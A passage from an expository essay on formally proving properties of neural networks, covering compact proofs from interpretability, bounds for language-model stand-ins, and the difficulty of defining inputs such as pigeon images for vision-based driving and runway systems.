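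Two other parts of the network contribute very little. One makes attention depend on a number's position in the list, and removing it changed average accuracy only from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. The other lets the last number influence the scores without going through the attention head.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

This account describes the real weights only approximately. Gross and colleagues set the unexplained parts to the most damaging values they could take, whereas patching would hold them at fixed values. If the network would still give the right answer in that worst case, it also gives the right answer with the actual values.

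Each proof has two parts. A written argument shows that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation never returns more than the network's true accuracy. A computer then runs the calculation on one network's weights to get a lower bound on its accuracy. A mistaken explanation of how the network works can make this bound too low to be useful, but can't make it false.

The cubic proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the list (60, 12, 59, 30), the last number has a special role because the network produces its answer at that position. The computer checks simpler lists that keep the 60 and the final 30 and use at most one other number from the list, such as (60, 12, 12, 30) and (60, 59, 59, 30). If the network answers 60 for all of these, it must also answer 60 for the original list, whose scores are in effect a blend of theirs. The computer therefore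 needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, so the work scales with 64³ rather than 64⁴, which gives the proof its name.

The sub-cubic proof uses more of the explanation. Attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller, so the computer can group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case among them. It counts lists whose second-largest number is too close to the maximum as errors, without checking them.

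| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved | Lists not cleared, out of 16.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 10.9 million |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every list, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times less computation than the cubic proof, but the accuracy it guarantees is another 25 points lower.

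The last two rows of the table are probably the best evidence that understanding strengthens a proof, because the proofs in them take about the same amount of computation. Suppose a computer needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but there are too many combinations of x, y and z to try them all. It can minimise f and g separately, but it may then use one value of y in f and another in g. The same error occurred in the interval arithmetic example, where one pigeon had two values for featheriness. If g depends strongly on y and hardly at all on z, the computer can reduce the error by averaging g over z, adding this average to f before minimising, and minimising only the small remainder separately. Choosing where to do this requires knowing which parts of the network hardly vary. Gross and colleagues knew this from their explanation, and the refinement doubled the bound.

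They found further evidence when they applied the same type of proof to all 151 networks. Those that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get better bounds.

The proofs save more computation as the lists get longer. For lists of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent. Sampling gave a higher estimate, about 99.5 per cent, but only the proof covers all 64²⁰ lists.

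In the toy network, a little more understanding greatly raises the accuracy that engineers can prove. Suppose they understand the first three terms of its formula but know only that the last term lies between 0 and 4. To assume the worst, they add 4 to every pigeon's score. The first three terms are never below −2.1, so the engineers can't clear any pigeons, and they prove an accuracy of 0 per cent. Now suppose they also know that the third neuron is off unless redness and featheriness add up to more than 1.98. When it is off, the last term is 0, and the first three terms never exceed −0.1, so the engineers can clear those pigeons. Counting all the others as errors, they prove an accuracy of 99.96 per cent, close to the true 99.98 per cent. The uncleared pigeons, one in 2,500, include every pigeon that the network misclassifies.

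### Why small errors add up to useless bounds

The toy network has one unexplained term, but a real network has many, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny transformers. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for almost all of the result. They tried to save work by simplifying each matrix before multiplying, which left a small error in each. Because they didn't know how these errors would combine, they had to assume that the errors reinforced one another as much as possible. Their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

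A simple example shows the gap between typical and worst cases. Suppose a score has 10,000 unexplained contributions, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1 in size. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 in size unless we can rule out that all the signs are the same.

Depth makes this worse, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. If a layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor K, and its own explanation is off by at most δ, then

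error limit after the layer = K × (error limit before it) + δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 10.2 after ten layers and about 10,500 after twenty. The actual error may stay near 0.01, because a layer may magnify only a few kinds of difference, and these errors may not be among them. But a proof needs a reason why they are not, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason that a human could understand. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with heuristic arguments about typical cases, though this would give up the guarantee.

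### From an average to a particular error

A proved average of 95.31 per cent is little help to an engineer worried about one particular error. It leaves up to about 787,000 lists uncleared and doesn't identify them. The networks get only about 13,000 lists wrong on average, so about 98 per cent of the uncleared lists are false alarms.

Suppose the network must never overlook a 63. There are 1,024,255 lists that contain one. For all the average shows, the network could be wrong on more than three quarters of them. The engineer needs a different theorem:

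for all lists x that contain a 63, the score of 63 is higher than every other score

Gross and colleagues use a general form of theorem that can express this. It gives a lower bound on the average of any precisely defined measure over any chosen distribution of inputs. The engineer would restrict the inputs to lists with a 63, count 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and prove that the average is exactly 1. Proving an average of at least 0.999999 would not be enough, because a single error among 1,024,255 equally likely lists lowers the average by less than a millionth.

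The method could supply such a theorem in some cases. For each group of lists, it determines whether the network must be right, and it combines the results into an average only at the end. An engineer could keep the intermediate results and check whether the groups proved correct include every list with a 63. Gross and colleagues make the related point that their separate bounds for parts of the input space yield a bound for any distribution of valid lists, even one chosen by an adversary. But the results they report are average accuracies, not proofs that a particular error never happens.

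The sub-cubic proof would probably fail on this example, because it counts lists such as (63, 62, 5, 20) as errors without checking them. The engineer could use a slower method to check only those lists, which are also a good place to look for a witness. A narrower claim would be easier to prove. For example, to show that the network never answers with a number below 32 when the list contains a 63, the engineer has to compare the score of 63 with only 32 others.

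### A complete proof for a small task

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, went from an explanation to a proof without exceptions, though for a very small task. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying out both in turn, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

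This is the task for which two earlier teams had proposed contradictory mechanisms. Wu and colleagues turned one of those explanations into a proof, and it gave a bound of 0 per cent for every network. They then found some structure that both teams had missed and built a new proof on it:

1. Construct an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer in the idealised network. The explanation implies a symmetry that makes this lead the same for every input, so one run is enough.
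3. For each input, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. Clear the input if the lead is larger than the limit.

The same reasoning extends a proof about a compressed copy to the original network, with the lead as the margin and the departure as the residual. It applies to each input separately, so it shows which inputs the proof covers.

The new proof established an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, but established nothing for roughly half of them. The average bound was 50.4 per cent. In at least one case, Wu and colleagues obtained a bound of 100 per cent, which proves the network correct by ruling out an error on any of the 14,400 inputs. That proof rests on an explanation of how the network works.

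The practical gain is small so far. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The advantage should grow for larger tasks, because the computation needed to try every input rises with the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the computation for the proof rises with the square.

The networks' average accuracy was 100 per cent, so a bound of 0 indicated a gap in the explanation rather than a fault in the network. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of them departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. More familiar tests might not have revealed the gap. One of the earlier explanations could not fit a particular network, yet when the researchers altered parts of that network, the results were still in the direction the explanation predicted. They caution that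 a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

*Evaluating Explanations* calls such proofs a promising approach because they take account of many of the qualities of a good explanation. Jaburi is an author of both papers, so this endorsement isn't independent.

### Neurons as rectangles

The networks that pick the largest number have no layer of ReLU neurons, usually the hardest part of a transformer to explain. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers with 512 such neurons and roughly 200,000 weights. Their task was to add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

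They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one thin rectangle. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the rectangles together approximate

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c))

where the integral covers a full circle and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b on the clock, so this calculation favours the correct answer.

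To turn this into a bound, Yip and colleagues calculated the most that the rectangles' area could differ from the true area. The main part of the curve has a slope of at most 2, so its height within a rectangle can't differ from the rectangle's height by more than twice the distance from the neuron's angle. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the neurons and covers every pair of inputs at once.

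In the network they examined most closely, this proved that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent of the typical size of the result, depending on the frequency. The actual error was only 3 to 5 per cent. The bound is loose mainly because it leaves out an effect the researchers couldn't calculate efficiently: rectangles that are too wide in one place partly make up for gaps in another. This is the compounding problem again, even though they understand this network's mechanism unusually well. The bound also applies to the output of the layer of neurons, not to the network's answers, so it doesn't prove that any sum is correct. Trying all 3,481 pairs would check every answer almost at once.

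### Attempts on language models

So far, researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents a way to generate them. The method uses a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers at once with one shared list of features. The proof propagates the error through the network layer by layer, using the formula with K and δ above.

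The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got a useful bound within a single layer of neurons, but not for the whole model. Much of the difficulty arises when several features act on the same neuron, because ReLU then responds to their sum rather than to each one separately. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total feature input to a neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80 per cent but increased its reconstruction error by about 20 per cent. The higher share should make later proofs easier. However, the target is a bound on the model's average loss over its training data, so even a tight bound would not show that a rare error never happens.

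Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, got firm bounds for larger models by treating each layer on its own. Most of their results are for GPT-2, an older language model whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. They compared each layer's output with that of its stand-in, a sparse autoencoder or similar network that researchers read instead of the layer itself. A verifier then calculated a limit on the difference that holds for every input in a region around a sentence and its rewordings.

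For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the typical certified difference was below 1 in every entry, about as large as the shifts that rewording a sentence can cause in the model itself. The differences grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the stand-ins there still allow meaningful interpretation. A direct search for bad inputs also found larger differences in those layers, so overestimation by the verifier doesn't explain the growth. Retraining the stand-in at layer 6 with verification in mind cut its certified limit by about 90 per cent.

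This gives a limit on the remainder that holds throughout a region, which earlier measurements of sparse autoencoders lacked. It doesn't yet cover a whole model. Joining the layers into one proof requires the region certified for each layer to contain everything the previous layer can produce, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the region was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff add that a stand-in can match its layer closely and still lack a feature for something unsafe, so an auditor reading the features would miss it.

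### Debuggability as the goal

Neel Somani, who also works on turning parts of networks into verified programs, thinks the field should give up on proofs about whole models and aim for what he calls debuggability. It has three steps:

- Localise: find the mechanism responsible for an error. Ideally, a search over a bounded domain also shows whether the error can occur without the mechanism, and whether the mechanism can be active without the error.
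- Intervene: change the mechanism so that the error disappears from the domain and nothing else there gets worse.
- Certify: prove that this has worked for every input in the domain.

The term covers more than ordinary debugging because the third step is a correctness claim, so Somani regards formal verification as indispensable. Engineers might prove, for example, that a circuit can't activate a forbidden feature on a given domain, or can't bypass a safeguard unless some other feature is active. He doesn't expect anyone to prove that a leading model never produces harmful output. Even with a formal definition of "harmful", he thinks no existing or foreseeable technique could cover the space of possible inputs.

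All three steps work on the toy network. The error occurs only when the third neuron is on, though not every time it is on, and deleting that neuron leaves a network that provably never misreads a pigeon. Here the domain happens to include all pigeons, so the certificate proves the full correctness claim.

Somani compares this with work on the web browser Chrome. He argues that nobody can prove Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely, that its sandbox blocks certain kinds of escape, and that a patch removes a flaw without creating new ones. The comparison is a good argument for narrow claims, because a guarantee about one routine is worth having even if the rest of the browser has none.

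The comparison with ordinary software makes the task look easier than it is. Gross and colleagues note that even there, people have verified very few large projects, and none comparable to a large transformer. Memory safety also has a definition that applies to any program, and programmers set a routine's boundaries when they write it, whereas a circuit's boundaries are a researcher's hypothesis. Other parts of the network may produce the same output by another route, so a proof about the circuit rules out the error only if it comes with a bound on the residual. Somani expects formal search to expose any such bypass, but the search would have to cover the rest of the network, where the bounds for language models become useless.

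The sandbox, by contrast, protects the computer without anyone having to understand the code inside it. The equivalent in a car would be a short, conventional program that allows hard braking for a stop sign only if a map also shows one at that spot. Engineers could prove that this program follows its rule whatever the network outputs. The network might still mistake a pigeon for a stop sign, but the car would not brake hard for it unless the map showed a sign there.

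## Stating the error precisely enough to prove its absence

Engineers can prove that a car brakes hard only near a mapped stop sign, and the proof doesn't require a definition of what a pigeon looks like. To prove that the network itself never misreads a pigeon, they would need to define exactly which camera images show a pigeon, and nobody has done that.

### What a perfect prover would still lack

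Suppose a prover could instantly settle any precise claim about any network. Given the toy network and the claim that s is never above 0 when featheriness is at least 0.5, it would return the pigeon at (1, 1) as a counterexample. That claim is precise only because the toy network was defined to have an input called featheriness. A typical colour photograph reaches a classifier as 150,528 brightness values, none of which measures feathers, so for a real network the engineer would have no precise claim to give the prover.

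This problem is separate from the amount of computation a proof takes, because computing power can't supply a missing definition. The set of all lists of 20 whole numbers is far too large to check item by item, but it is clearly defined, so a cleverer method can cover it. For real-world images, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to mathematically model the range that a system might receive.

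The rules are often short. In a post based on a 2021 talk, the research company Galois gives the example of a driving instructor's warning that a situation is dangerous if the crosswalk contains a pedestrian. A computer handles that logic easily, but it is hard to define "pedestrian" and "crosswalk" in a way that holds in any light, at any angle and whatever the person is wearing.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why we shouldn't expect to define a stop sign in terms of pixels. The definition would have to capture the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign.

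A proof about pigeons doesn't need an exact definition of a pigeon image. Let P be the true set of pigeon images and Q a set that we can define. If Q contains all of P, and the network never outputs "stop sign" on Q, then the network never misreads a pigeon as a stop sign. Q may also contain paper bags and random static, but it must leave out real stop signs, because the network should output "stop sign" on those. Defining Q is still hard, because a rule that separates every pigeon from every stop sign is already most of a sign recogniser. Even a definition in words needs care, since it has to exclude an image of a pigeon perched on a stop sign.

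Nobody can prove that Q contains all of P, because P has no definition. The evidence has to come from examples. If 3,000 random photographs of pigeons all fall inside Q, then at most one pigeon in 1,000 lies outside it, with 95 per cent confidence. Together with the proof, this limits the network's error rate on pigeons to one in 1,000. But an engineer who tested the network on the same 3,000 photographs and found no errors would get the same limit without the proof.

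The proof guarantees that the error cannot occur on any input in Q, even if the inputs' frequencies change or an attacker chooses them. Engineers can also reuse a well-tested Q for the next network. But for ordinary pigeons, the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence about Q.

### Photographs and their neighbours

The most common stand-in is the small neighbourhood used in proofs of local robustness. A person decides that the original photograph shows a pigeon, and everyone assumes that the slight changes allowed within the neighbourhood can't turn it into anything else. Both judgements are easy to accept, which is probably why the approach is so popular.

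It also covers very little. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, object that neighbourhoods of this kind capture noise but miss meaningful changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway. Widening them doesn't help, because they start to include pictures of other things while still leaving out some pigeons. For example, halving the light on a pigeon can lower a bright pixel by about 128 of its 256 levels. A neighbourhood wide enough to allow that also contains an even blend of the pigeon photograph with any photograph of a stop sign, because no pixel in the blend is more than 128 levels from the original.

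### Every picture that a generator can draw

Katz and colleagues studied a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its wing. The steering network receives 8 × 16 grey-scale images, so it has 128 inputs, and nobody can write down which combinations of 128 numbers look like a runway. So they replaced the camera with a network that generates images.

Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one network to generate images and a second to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two "latent" numbers that account for other variation, such as which part of a painted dash is in view. They simplified the generator and connected it to the steering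 network to form a single network with four inputs.

The generator replaces an undefined domain of images with a box of generator inputs. The aircraft's possible positions and headings were divided into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering commands that any image from the generator could produce, and the equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. From a large set of starting points, the aircraft provably stays on the runway. If it starts anywhere on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it provably gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds. Both properties are defined by the aircraft's position and heading, so they don't require a description of a forbidden image.

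The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To see what it leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. They found that one version of the generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the painted dashes, and they used a better version to verify the steering network. They also excluded the outer fifth of each latent number's range because images there often contained flaws. This hardly changed the distances, but it shows how much the domain depends on engineering judgement.

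A generator can miss an error even if every input it leaves out is close to one it can draw. Suppose a generator draws pigeons for the toy network but never goes above 0.97 in redness or featheriness. It covers 91 per cent of pigeons, and every missing one lies within 0.043 of one it can draw. The third neuron stays off for all the pigeons it draws, so a verifier would prove the original network correct on them. But the score rises from −1.07 at (0.97, 0.97) to 2.9 at (1, 1). To cover the missing pigeons, the engineers would have to extend the proof to everything within 0.043 of a drawn pigeon, and the extended proof would fail at the corner because the network is wrong there.

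The more recent *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies an emergency braking system that has to stop a car before it hits a stationary obstacle. The image generator has more meaningful settings because each latent number stands for a physical condition, such as the lighting, and a range of values therefore corresponds to a range of conditions that an engineer can describe. The generator has only 29,000 parameters and draws 32 × 32 colour images of a simulated road. The verification splits the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

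| Generator | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells refuted | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale GAN | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey-scale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, with physical settings | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The undecided cells in the last row include 1,822 that had not yet been analysed. Most of the refuted cells probably have nothing to do with the camera. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs almost 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. In about 32 per cent of the combinations of starting distance and speed, the car has too little room to stop even under full braking.

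Akinwande and colleagues state that their main limitation is the lack of a formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces. They measured the match on simulated images only. On a scale where 1 means that two images have the same structure, their generator scored 0.823 on images kept out of training, compared with 0.489 for an earlier generator.

One way to check a generator is to verify it too. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of competition problems about a network that draws a vehicle at a requested distance. The verifier has to prove that the vehicle in the drawing appears at about that distance. But a second network uses the drawing to estimate the distance, so the proof depends on that network being right.

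Other projects also depend on a generator. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes its specifications over the internal codes of a different kind of image generator. It also trains the generator on altered images so that the codes reflect sensor noise and changing surroundings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generators that imitate real-world changes in the input, and acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. It adds that a failed proof is also useful, because it may reveal conditions on which the generator had too little training.

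### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues let another network decide what an image shows. Suppose f controls the car and g is a separate network trained only to detect stop signs. The requirement becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can treat f and g as one larger network and search for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does not decelerate. For the pigeon claim, g would be a pigeon detector, and whenever g outputs "yes", f must not output "stop sign". The domain Q is then the set of images on which g outputs "yes", so an engineer can test whether a photograph belongs to Q by running g.

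Xie and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with a separate g for each of ten digits and ten signs. The networks were tiny. For the signs, f had three layers of 12 neurons and took pictures shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. The verifier proved that every sign network agreed with its g on every image that g accepted. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every problem but one, on which it ran out of time. They suspect that the sign networks passed because of the low resolution. A network would also pass if g accepted no images at all, so an engineer needs to check that g recognises real signs before relying on such a proof.

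For a related requirement, they used a g trained on ordinary pictures to reproduce its input. An image counts as realistic only if g can reproduce it closely. Without this condition, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked like the original data. With it, they looked much more like digits. This helps with debugging, because an engineer can learn more from a misread digit than from misread noise.

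The danger is that f and g may fail on the same images. Suppose the toy network's engineers can no longer measure featheriness and have to use a detector's estimate of it:

e = x2 − 6·ReLU(x1 − 0.9)

The estimate e is exact for a redness of up to 0.9 and too low above that, perhaps because the detector's training photographs included few pigeons at sunset. The engineers count an input as a pigeon if e is at least 0.5, which is true of 94 per cent of real pigeons. A verifier would prove that the original toy network, with its weight of 200, never outputs "stop sign" for any input the detector accepts. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover the pigeon at (1, 1), whose estimate is only 0.4, or any other pigeon that the network misreads.

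A detector that accepts too much is less dangerous. If it accepted every input with a featheriness of at least 0.2, the verifier would return the input at (1, 0.2), which is a stop sign. An engineer who looked at that input would recognise a false alarm and adjust the detector.

Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could publish reference networks. A public detector that many people had tried to fool would be a better definition than one a manufacturer trained in private, but it would still be a trained network with no definition to check it against.

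### Concepts read from inside the network

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) write requirements in everyday words. They use CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and captions into lists of 512 numbers and has learned to give a picture and its caption similar lists. They represent the concept "metallic" by averaging the lists for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". A picture counts as containing more of the concept when its list points more closely in the same direction as that average.

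Mangal and colleagues tested an image classifier called ResNet18, which also computes 512 numbers just before its answer. They fitted a formula that converts these numbers into CLIP's, and it accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's numbers on test pictures. They could then state requirements such as "if the network answers 'truck', the picture contains more of 'wheels' than of 'ears'". For road signs, an engineer might require more of "octagonal" than of "feathers" whenever the answer is "stop sign".

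The proof takes seconds because it covers only the network's last layer, which is a plain weighted sum. Its domain is a box in the space of the 512 numbers. For trucks, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value of each number over all the pictures that the network had classified as trucks. A new picture of a truck may fall outside this box, and many points inside it match no picture at all. Mangal and colleagues found that their requirements held only in small regions. Every requirement held exactly in a few boxes, but each of those boxes contained only a single point.

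A further problem with using this method to rule out an error is that it reads the concepts from the numbers inside the network under test. If the early layers turn a pigeon into numbers typical of a stop sign, the "feathers" reading will probably be low as well, and the requirement will seem to hold. Mangal and colleagues show a case consistent with this, in which ResNet18 classified a plane as a ship while CLIP classified the picture correctly. When they converted ResNet18's numbers and gave them to CLIP's classifier, it also output "ship".

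They describe their proofs as sound only relative to this way of reading concepts. The readings may still be useful for debugging, because a truck whose reading is higher for "ears" than for "wheels" deserves a closer look.

### Guarantees about the physical world

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general three-part scheme for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

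The emergency braking study is a small working example. Its world model consists of the image generator and the equations of motion, and its specification requires the car to stop before the obstacle. Clark Barrett is an author of both papers.

Andrew Dickson argued in an essay the same year that this approach won't give strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Formal verification deduces results from complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even if they had such rules, he doubts anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a proof to succeed.

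One reply is that a proof can rely on an incomplete description of the world. Engineers build safe bridges without tracking every molecule by assuming heavier loads than they expect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues likewise allow for uncertainty in the world model. In the braking problem, an engineer who isn't sure how well the brakes will work could assume a range of brake conditions, including very worn brakes.

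This reply works well for quantities that someone can measure and bound, such as speed, distance and braking force, but much less well for what a camera might record. A cautious engineer can widen the range of a scene generator's settings, such as lighting, but only if someone thought to include those settings. A generator that covers every kind of weather might still omit a low orange moon, and a real driving system has mistaken the moon for a traffic light. So Dickson seems to be right about perception, at least for now, but his argument has less force against proofs about how a car moves once it has correctly identified what is in front of it.

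### Putting the requirement on the whole car

The car maker can avoid defining "pigeon" by relying on the short program that allows hard braking for a stop sign only where a map also shows one. This works because the proof about that program holds for every possible image, whether it shows a pigeon, the moon or random static.

However, the car will miss more real signs. If the network overlooks 1 per cent of them and the map lacks a different 2 per cent, perhaps temporary signs at roadworks, the car now fails to brake for about 3 per cent. The manufacturer has replaced an error it could not define with one it can count, and whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous each error is.

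Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue for moving assurance from the model to the whole system, because good results for a single model don't show that the system around it behaves correctly. In one arrangement they recommend, a capable learned controller runs the system until a monitor detects danger, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. They also want each learned part to have a written contract that states the conditions it assumes and what its output should satisfy. When those conditions don't hold, the part should output "unknown" rather than a guess.

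Their proposal is a research agenda, and they acknowledge that errors in perception will carry over into the descriptions that the monitor checks. The choice of fallback also matters, because many systems fall back on stopping, and when a car has mistaken a pigeon for a stop sign, a hard stop is the accident to be avoided.

A second sensor is a weaker safeguard than the map, because the claim that two sensors are never wrong together is about images again. Multiplying the two error rates instead requires the independence that Butler and Finelli doubted, and a shared cause can spoil it badly. Suppose 1 per cent of pigeons appear against a sunset, and each of two camera networks misreads 2 per cent of those and no others:

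- Each network misreads 0.01 × 0.02 of all pigeons, or one in 5,000.
- If the errors were independent, both networks would misread the same pigeon once in 25 million.
- In fact, both misread it with a probability of 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.02, or once in 250,000.

The two networks err together 100 times as often as multiplying their error rates predicts, even though their errors at sunset are independent. If they were trained on the same photographs and misread the same pigeons at sunset, they would err together once in 5,000 times, and the second network would add no protection. A map is a better second check because sunsets don't affect it. That advantage disappears if the map maker found the signs by running the same network on pictures from passing cars.

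Safety standards already address part of this. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in road vehicles, engineers may divide a safety requirement between two components only if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent. Its 2018 edition recommends but does not require formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four risk levels. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a newer document for AI in road vehicles, calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI's errors pose no unreasonable risk.

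The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates explanation from assurance. Explanations should help developers, investigators and crews understand what a system did. Evidence that the system performs well on new inputs and withstands disturbances has to come from "learning assurance", which covers the data, training and tests. Applicants must also describe the conditions in which the system will operate. For a runway camera, these can include the weather, time of day and type of runway, which engineers can specify without defining what a runway looks like in pixels.
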